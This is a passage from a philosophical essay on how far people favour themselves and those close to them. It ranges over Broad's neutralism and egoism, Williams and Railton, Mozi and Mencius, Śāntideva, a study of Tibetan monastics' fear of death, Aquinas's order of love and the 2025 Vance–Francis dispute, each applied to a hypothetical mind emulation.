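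A further question could test how much of Ben's love is for Clara herself and how much is for "my wife". Ben would imagine that he is the emulation and remembers marrying Clara, but that she lives with the original and regards only the original as her husband. If Ben would still give up as much for her, he is attached to Clara herself. If he would give up much less, a good part of his concern was for "my wife".

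The main difficulty is that participants who imagine being an emulation will know they aren't one. Some may favour the original because that is who they really are. The researchers could estimate how common this is by having other participants imagine waking up as a stranger and asking whether they would then favour the stranger over their present selves. People who move house don't have to imagine anything, so their answers would be more reliable, but those answers could only show how much people care about "here".

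## How moral and religious traditions treat self and others

People differ widely in how much they favour themselves and those close to them, and moral traditions disagree about how much they should. The philosopher C. D. Broad, in *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines*, distinguished two kinds of answer. Either everybody ought ultimately to aim at the same state of affairs, or each agent has a different ultimate end.

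Broad called the first kind of view neutralism. A neutralist tries to bring about the greatest balance of good over bad experiences among all conscious beings, present and future. She has no special duty to herself as such or to others as such, so her aim has the form U(w) and her self-weight is 1. Ana and Ben could both be neutralists and still act differently. Each might look after their own parents because each knows best what those parents need, but this would be justified only by how well it served their shared aim.

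Egoism gives Ana and Ben different aims, because each should seek their own good. Pure altruism, with its self-weight of 0, also gives them different aims, though less obviously, because each leaves out their own good. The two altruistic aims still overlap a great deal, since the good of everyone other than Ana and Ben counts the same in both.

Broad thought that ordinary morality fits none of these theories. Most people believe they owe more to their parents, children, friends and benefactors than to strangers, and that the relationship itself is the reason. He called this self-referential altruism. On his definition, Ana's obligation to her mother is more urgent than her obligation to Ben if she ought to make sure her mother has reached some minimum level of well-being before considering Ben. A higher minimum makes the obligation more urgent.

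### Utilitarianism

Utilitarians are neutralists. Sidgwick's argument for their view depends on taking up the point of view of the universe, but Broad gave one that doesn't. Suppose Ana can either gain 5 units of welfare while Ben loses 20, or gain 4 while he loses 1. The second choice does more good, but an egoist has to say that Ana ought to make the first. A pure altruist has the same problem in reverse, since she must sometimes ruin herself to make others slightly better off. So anyone who finds it self-evident that the right act is the one with the best consequences must be a neutralist.

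Bernard Williams objected in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) that utilitarianism asks people to treat their own deepest commitments as if they belonged to somebody else. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. George hears of a job in a weapons laboratory that will go to a more zealous researcher if he turns it down. A utilitarian would tell him to take the job and work slowly. Williams thought this would alienate George from his actions, because he would have to drop the convictions he has built his life around whenever other people's plans made that useful. George's aim is indexical because he wants not to make weapons himself, even though fewer weapons will exist if he takes the job.

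Peter Railton replied in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) that someone can have an impartial aim without always consulting it. In his example, Juan and Linda live in different cities and see each other every other week. When Linda seems low, Juan makes an extra trip, although the fare could have helped pay for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton granted that sending the money might have been the right act, but he argued that a man who always sent it could hardly love anyone deeply and might do less good over his life than Juan. So a utilitarian can have reason to become someone like Juan, who sometimes does the wrong thing out of love.

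This is a good but conditional defence of Juan's habits. If he learned that a colder person would do more good, he ought to try to become one. The defence is weaker for George, because utilitarians can approve of his scruples only if people with such scruples generally do more good than people without them.

Utilitarians also give a benefit the same weight whenever it occurs. Frank Ramsey, in a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, called it "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones, and blamed this on a weak imagination. Even at a discount rate of 1% a year, one life today would count for as much as about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now. Utilitarians can still give less weight to future benefits that may never arrive, because that discounts for uncertainty rather than for the date.

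Longtermists, such as the philosopher William MacAskill, argue that improving the far future is a key moral priority, since most of the people who will ever live may be born then. If they are right, utilitarianism becomes even more demanding. Ramsey admitted that his rule called for far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. Williams's complaint is also stronger if the claims of countless future people can override George's projects too.

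A utilitarian Ana should let an emulation take her place whenever that would do more good, and she should not treat the fact that the emulation isn't her as a loss in itself. She would also have to give the emulation's welfare the same weight as her own.

### Egoism

In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore claimed that egoism contradicts itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

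1. If Ana enjoys something, the enjoyment belongs to her, but its goodness doesn't belong to anybody.
2. So when she calls it "my own good", she can only mean that it is good, absolutely, that she should have it.
3. If that is good absolutely, everyone else has as much reason to aim at it as she has.
4. An egoist holds that each person's happiness is the only thing that person ought to aim at for its own sake.
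5. So an egoist must hold that each of many different things is the only good thing there is, which is a contradiction.

Moore used the same argument against Sidgwick's suggestion that a just God could reconcile self-interest with benevolence. Moore answered that God could only change the facts, and that no change in the facts would resolve a contradiction.

Broad denied that there was any contradiction. An egoist can answer Moore much as she answered Nagel, by saying that Ben's enjoyment is exactly as good as her own, but that her duty is to produce good experiences in herself and his is to produce them in himself. Moore, like Sidgwick, had simply assumed that there must be one state of affairs that everyone ought to aim at.

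Broad seems right to me. Moore assumed that anything worth aiming at has the form U(w), in the notation for centred worlds, and then objected that the egoist's aim doesn't. But Broad only showed that egoism is consistent. He thought common sense would reject it as grossly immoral, and doubted that anyone would accept it unless they already believed that people can't act any other way.

He also compared how egoists and altruists could respond to the argument that the right act always does the most good. An altruist could reply that if self-sacrifice is valuable in itself, a generous act might be best even when its consequences are not quite the best. An egoist has no similar reply, because nobody thinks that sacrificing other people for one's own benefit is valuable in itself.

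Common sense doesn't favour neutralism either. Broad's *Self and Others* suggests that a neutralist could reply that the societies that flourish are those whose members put their own group first, so history would have made partial moralities seem true to most people even if neutralism were correct. Egoists could give their critics the same reply, since a society of egoists would probably not have flourished.

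An egoist should accept an emulation in her place only if it will be her or she can make use of it. If it is another person, it will have inherited her egoism and will look after itself. A self-referential altruist might let an emulation support her parents. But Broad thought that, according to common sense, people have a strong obligation to develop their own powers and hardly any to make themselves happy. Ana could not meet the obligation to develop her own powers by having an emulation prove theorems for her.

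### Mozi's friend and Mencius's nephew

Mozi, who taught in China in the late fifth and early fourth centuries BCE, was the first major rival to Confucius and his followers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi*, he taught *jian'ai*, or impartial concern, which makes no distinction between oneself and others or between associates and strangers. He blamed war, theft and oppression on partiality, and argued that people who regarded other states as they regard their own would not attack them.

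Mozi's best-known argument, in the Chinese Text Project's *Universal Love III*, concerns a man who is leaving for war or a mission to a distant country and may not come back. He has to leave his parents, wife and children with one of two friends. The first is partial and thinks he can't be expected to care for a friend's parents as he does for his own, so he lets his friends go hungry and leaves them unburied when they die. The second believes in caring for a friend's parents as his own, and he feeds, nurses and buries his friends accordingly. Mozi thought nobody would be foolish enough to choose the partial friend. He concluded that people who object to universal love contradict themselves, because they would choose it in practice. He made the same argument about two rulers during an epidemic, only one of whom looks after his people.

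The traveller may not be contradicting himself, though. He wants other people to be impartial because he is partial to his own family. Each of us could want everyone else to be impartial while still favouring our own relatives. Mozi also lets the traveller choose between only two friends, and the partial one is unusually callous. A partial man might well put his own children first and still feed a friend's. In a famine, the impartial friend might give the family's rice to hungrier strangers. The best choice would be a friend who is partial to the traveller's family.

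Mozi had a separate answer for people who feared that impartial concern would make them bad sons. A good son wants others to treat his parents well, and he can bring this about by treating their parents well first. Mozi quoted a line about throwing back a plum when someone throws us a peach. This argument gives even a partial son a reason to be kind to strangers' parents, but only if the strangers are likely to return the favour. A further problem, according to *Loy on inclusive care and partial virtue*, is that being a good son isn't simply a matter of how much one benefits or harms one's parents.

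Mozi answered critics who thought universal love was impossible by arguing that rulers had persuaded people to do harder things. When one lord admired slender waists, his subjects ate only one meal a day and had to hold on to walls to stand. Mozi was confident that a ruler could spread universal love too, by rewarding it and punishing its opposite.

Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, thought Mozi's doctrine of impartial care was inhuman. In a passage cited by This Is the Way, a podcast on Chinese philosophy, he complained that to care impartially is to have no father, and that people without fathers or rulers are animals. He argued more fully in an exchange with Yi Zhi, a Mohist who had buried his parents lavishly although Mozi recommended plain funerals. Yi Zhi said that people should care equally for everyone but begin with their parents. Mencius asked whether he really believed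 a man feels the same affection for a neighbour's baby as for his brother's son. He said that Heaven gives things one root and that Yi Zhi had given them two.

Scholars disagree about what the two roots are. The podcast suggests that one is human nature and the other may be doctrine, so that Yi Zhi followed his feelings at the funeral and Mozi's teaching when he argued. *Normative Theory in the Mencius* takes Mencius to be objecting that Mohists held particularist and universalist attitudes at once. On either reading, the difficulty resembles the one Railton faced, since Juan also has an impartial theory and partial feelings. Railton thought the theory could justify such feelings, whereas Mencius thought that someone whose theory and feelings have different sources is divided.

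Mencius's question about the nephew concerns what people feel, and Mozi could answer that feelings change when rulers encourage it. But Mozi's own examples are of behaviour, such as eating less, and a ruler can enforce that without making anybody love a stranger. Mencius thought that anyone would be alarmed to see a child about to fall into a well, whoever the child was. He believed love should begin in the family and extend outwards to strangers, becoming weaker as it goes, so each person has different people to put first.

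Mozi's traveller is choosing a deputy to look after his family. Ana's emulation would be the kind of friend he should want, since it loves her family as its own, but a Mohist would prefer a deputy who cared equally about everyone else's family. A Confucian could let the emulation send Ana's parents money, but would probably not accept it as a daughter in her place. Confucius says in the *Analects* that if he doesn't take part in a sacrifice himself, it is as though he had not sacrificed.

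### Pain without an owner

Mozi and Mencius both assumed that there are people to care about. Buddhists deny that anyone has a lasting self, and Śāntideva, an Indian monk, used this to argue for impartial concern. He probably lived between the late seventh and mid-eighth centuries, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His poem *Bodhicaryāvatāra* describes how to become a bodhisattva, someone who seeks enlightenment for the sake of all beings.

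His argument occupies three verses of the eighth chapter:

1. What we call "myself" is a series of events or a collection of parts, and is only as real as a line of ants or a marching army.
2. So there is nobody who owns a pain.
3. So no pain can have a special claim on anyone because it is hers.
4. Pain is to be prevented because it is pain.
5. So all pain is to be prevented alike, whoever seems to have it.

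The comparison with ants and armies comes from the translation in the Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.101*. The foundation also gives a translation of the next verse, in which Śāntideva asks, "What use is there in drawing boundaries?" A few verses earlier, he asks a question that Sidgwick would have recognised. If someone ignores other people's pain because it doesn't hurt him, why does he protect himself from future pain, which doesn't hurt him now either?

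An imagined critic then asks why anyone should prevent pain if it belongs to no one. Śāntideva replies, in the Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.103*, that all beings want to avoid it. He concludes that either all pain should be avoided or none should, not even one's own.

Even with this reply, a person who became convinced that her pain had no owner might start to care about everyone's pain, as Śāntideva wants, or she might stop caring about her own. The agreement he appeals to doesn't decide between these responses, because Ana may want only her own pain to stop, and Ben only his.

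Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism, went further and argued that Śāntideva had destroyed the bodhisattva's path, because a bodhisattva needs somebody to be compassionate to. Wetlesen (2002) explains in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?* that Williams conceded Śāntideva could have avoided this problem by treating persons as conventionally real, as armies are. That would restore people who suffer, but also the difference between Ana's pain and Ben's, and an egoist could say that her conventional self was the one she cared about. Wetlesen notes that Williams seems to assume a conventional person must be an individual. If it could be something wider, such as a community, the egoist's reply would be weaker.

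Garfield, Jenkins and Priest (2014) report that the verses on ownerless suffering in Śāntideva's poem appear to be later additions by an anonymous editor, and that people probably recited the poem as part of a ritual. If they did, the poem may have been meant more to change how people feel through repetition than to win an argument.

### What Tibetan monastics fear

Researchers can test whether the doctrine changes how people feel. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) compared Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans who were either Christian or not religious. They expected people who denied a lasting self to be less afraid of death and more generous.

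They first asked 520 people, 60 of them monastics, how connected they were to the person they would be in a week, a year and five years. The scale ran from 0 ("completely different") to 100 ("exactly the same"). All the monastics answered 0 when asked about the person they would be in five years. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that they had a core self that stayed the same.

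A larger group of 1,585 people, including 300 monastics, rated their fears about dying in a year's time on the same seven-point scale. Four items concerned what the researchers called self-annihilation, such as fear of "the loss and destruction of the self".

To measure generosity, the researchers asked 1,181 people to imagine that they and a stranger each had six months to live, and that there was one dose of a medicine that would give them six more months. They had to say whether they would keep the dose if it would give the stranger one more month, two more months, and so on up to more than five years.

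| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Never gave the medicine away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (not religious) | 26% (Christian), 31% (not religious) |

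The monastics rejected the self most firmly, yet they were the most afraid of losing it and the least willing to give up the medicine. Assuming an extra month is worth as much to a stranger as to oneself, nearly three quarters of them had a self-weight above 10. They also knew what their tradition recommended. When asked what reassured them about death, 95% ticked the statement that no self stays the same anyway. The researchers also asked thirty Buddhist scholars to answer as a good Buddhist should, and they put the proper fear of self-annihilation at only 2.23.

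The monastics were more afraid of death in some ways, but their combined score for all the fears on the questionnaire, including fears about family and punishment in the hereafter, was about the same as that of most other groups. They believed in an afterlife as strongly as the other religious groups did, so weaker belief in one doesn't explain their greater fear.

Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics accept the doctrine without having absorbed it. Someone who remembers her first kiss feels that it happened to her, even if she believes there is no self. Tibetan Buddhists themselves distinguish between a belief in the self that comes from philosophy and an innate one. Argument can remove the first, but only long meditation can remove the second. None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the study didn't test whether meditation has this effect. The researchers also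 suggest that the doctrine may weaken people's confidence that they will continue into another life without weakening their sense of continuing through this one. Death would then threaten the only self they still believe in.

The study doesn't show that the doctrine makes people afraid. Lay Tibetans also tended to reject a core self, and they had the lowest average fear of any group except the scholars' ideal. Something else about monastic life could be responsible. *Death and Happiness*, an ethnographic study of how Tibetan Buddhists approach dying, describes people fearing death because they understand it intimately. Monastics who have spent years contemplating death may find a question about it more vivid.

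The medicine question was hypothetical. A monk might also think he would do more for the world in six months than a randomly chosen stranger would in five years, and the researchers accept that they can't rule this out. They also can't rule out that the monastics were more honest than everybody else, though they see no reason to think so.

Despite these doubts, the results count against the hope that people would become less self-concerned merely by accepting an argument about personal identity. *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* treats them as evidence about Parfit's claim that his view of the self was consoling. Parfit may have been right about himself, but 300 people with a similar view and more instruction in it do not seem to have been consoled.

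For a Buddhist, whether an emulation would really be Ana has no deeper answer than whether she will still be Ana next year. Ana therefore has no special reason to refuse the emulation, and its pain would matter as much as hers. But if she is like the monastics, she could agree with all of this and still not want to be replaced.

### The order of love

Christians are supposed to love their neighbours as themselves, and in the parable of the Good Samaritan the neighbour is a stranger. Augustine, a bishop in the fourth and fifth centuries, wrote in *De Doctrina Christiana* that one ought to love everyone equally, but that nobody can do good to everyone. He concluded that people should attend mainly to those who are closest to them "by reason of place, time or any other circumstance", and he regarded this closeness as a kind of chance. Thomas Aquinas quotes the passage in *Summa Th. II-II*.

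On this account, Ana looks after the people near her for much the same reason that a lifeguard looks after one stretch of beach. Everybody has the same aim, and each person's part of the work depends on their circumstances. In the notation, her love has the form U(w), and only her tasks depend on who and where she is.

In the thirteenth century, Aquinas listed Augustine's remark as an objection to his own view. Another objection, in *Whether we ought to love one neighbor more than another?*, is that God is our one reason to love all our neighbours, so we ought to love them all equally. Aquinas answered that we should wish everyone the same good, eternal happiness, but love some people more intensely than others. He thought it unreasonable to help some people more while loving everyone equally, because love that comes from grace should be at least as orderly as natural feeling, which is stronger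 towards those who are closer.

Aquinas asked, among other things, whether a man should love his son more than his father, and whether the order of charity will last in heaven. According to the Catholic Treasury Network's summary, he thought that it will. He also thought that we naturally love our relatives more than others, and that a man loves his wife more intensely than his parents but his parents with greater reverence. In his view, each person should love her own soul more than her neighbour's, but her neighbour's soul more than her own body. She is not usually obliged to risk her life for someone else's physical welfare, though doing so freely belongs to the perfection of charity.

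Aquinas's view is close to that of Mencius, and it gives different people different priorities. But need also counts, along with closeness. In a later question on doing good, Aquinas wrote that one should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before one's own father, if the father's need is less urgent, and that no general rule can settle every case.

The order of love became a subject of political argument in January 2025, when J. D. Vance, the American vice president and a Catholic, defended the government's immigration policy on Fox News. He said that an American leader's compassion "belongs first to your fellow citizens" (quoted in Word on Fire, 2025). He called it a very Christian idea that people love their family first, then their neighbours, community and fellow citizens, and can attend to the rest of the world after that. He added that this didn't mean hating foreigners.

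Rory Stewart, a former British minister, called this "less Christian and more pagan tribal", ChurchLeaders' *Was What Vance Told Hannity About Immigration Actually a 'Christian Concept'?* reports. He cited Jesus's praise of those who lay down their lives for their friends. Vance told him to "just google 'ordo amoris'" (Latin for "order of love") in a post that Newsday dates to 30 January. Vance also asked whether Stewart really thought he had the same duties to a stranger thousands of miles away as to his own children.

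On 10 February, Pope Francis wrote to the American bishops to criticise the government's programme of mass deportations. In *Letter of the Holy Father Francis to the Bishops*, Francis (2025) wrote that Christian love "is not a concentric expansion of interests" that gradually reaches other people. He told the bishops to look for the true order of love in the parable of the Good Samaritan and in a fraternity open to everyone. He also recognised a nation's right to protect itself from violent criminals and to regulate migration, provided it didn't privilege some people by sacrificing others. The letter doesn't name Vance, but the Jesuit magazine *America* reported that some sources in Rome read the paragraph on love as a direct response to him.

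Vance's claim that people owe more to their own children than to distant strangers has good authority in Aquinas, and Word on Fire welcomed his remarks for that reason. But Vance described a sequence in which foreigners come last, whereas Aquinas held that a stranger in extreme need may come before a father. Broad's definition of urgency helps to show why this matters. If Ana must secure a minimum for her family before considering anyone else, what she has left for strangers depends on how high that minimum is. She may have plenty left if it is enough food and a safe home, but she will have nothing left if it is every advantage she could give her family.

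The parable doesn't refute a graded order of love. The Samaritan came across the wounded man on the road, and Augustine said that this kind of closeness, by place and chance, should guide people. Nor did the Samaritan have to choose between the man and his own children. But the two men belonged to hostile peoples, and a concentric order that put fellow citizens first would have given the Samaritan an excuse to walk past. Francis's objection is much stronger against using the order that way than against Vance's example of a parent.

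Neither Augustine nor Aquinas considered whether a copied mind could have a soul. If Ana's emulation had one, it would be her neighbour. She could ask it to do good works on her behalf, but it couldn't be saved in her place. Aquinas thought nobody should commit a sin even to free another from sin, because each of us has our own share in eternal happiness to look after.
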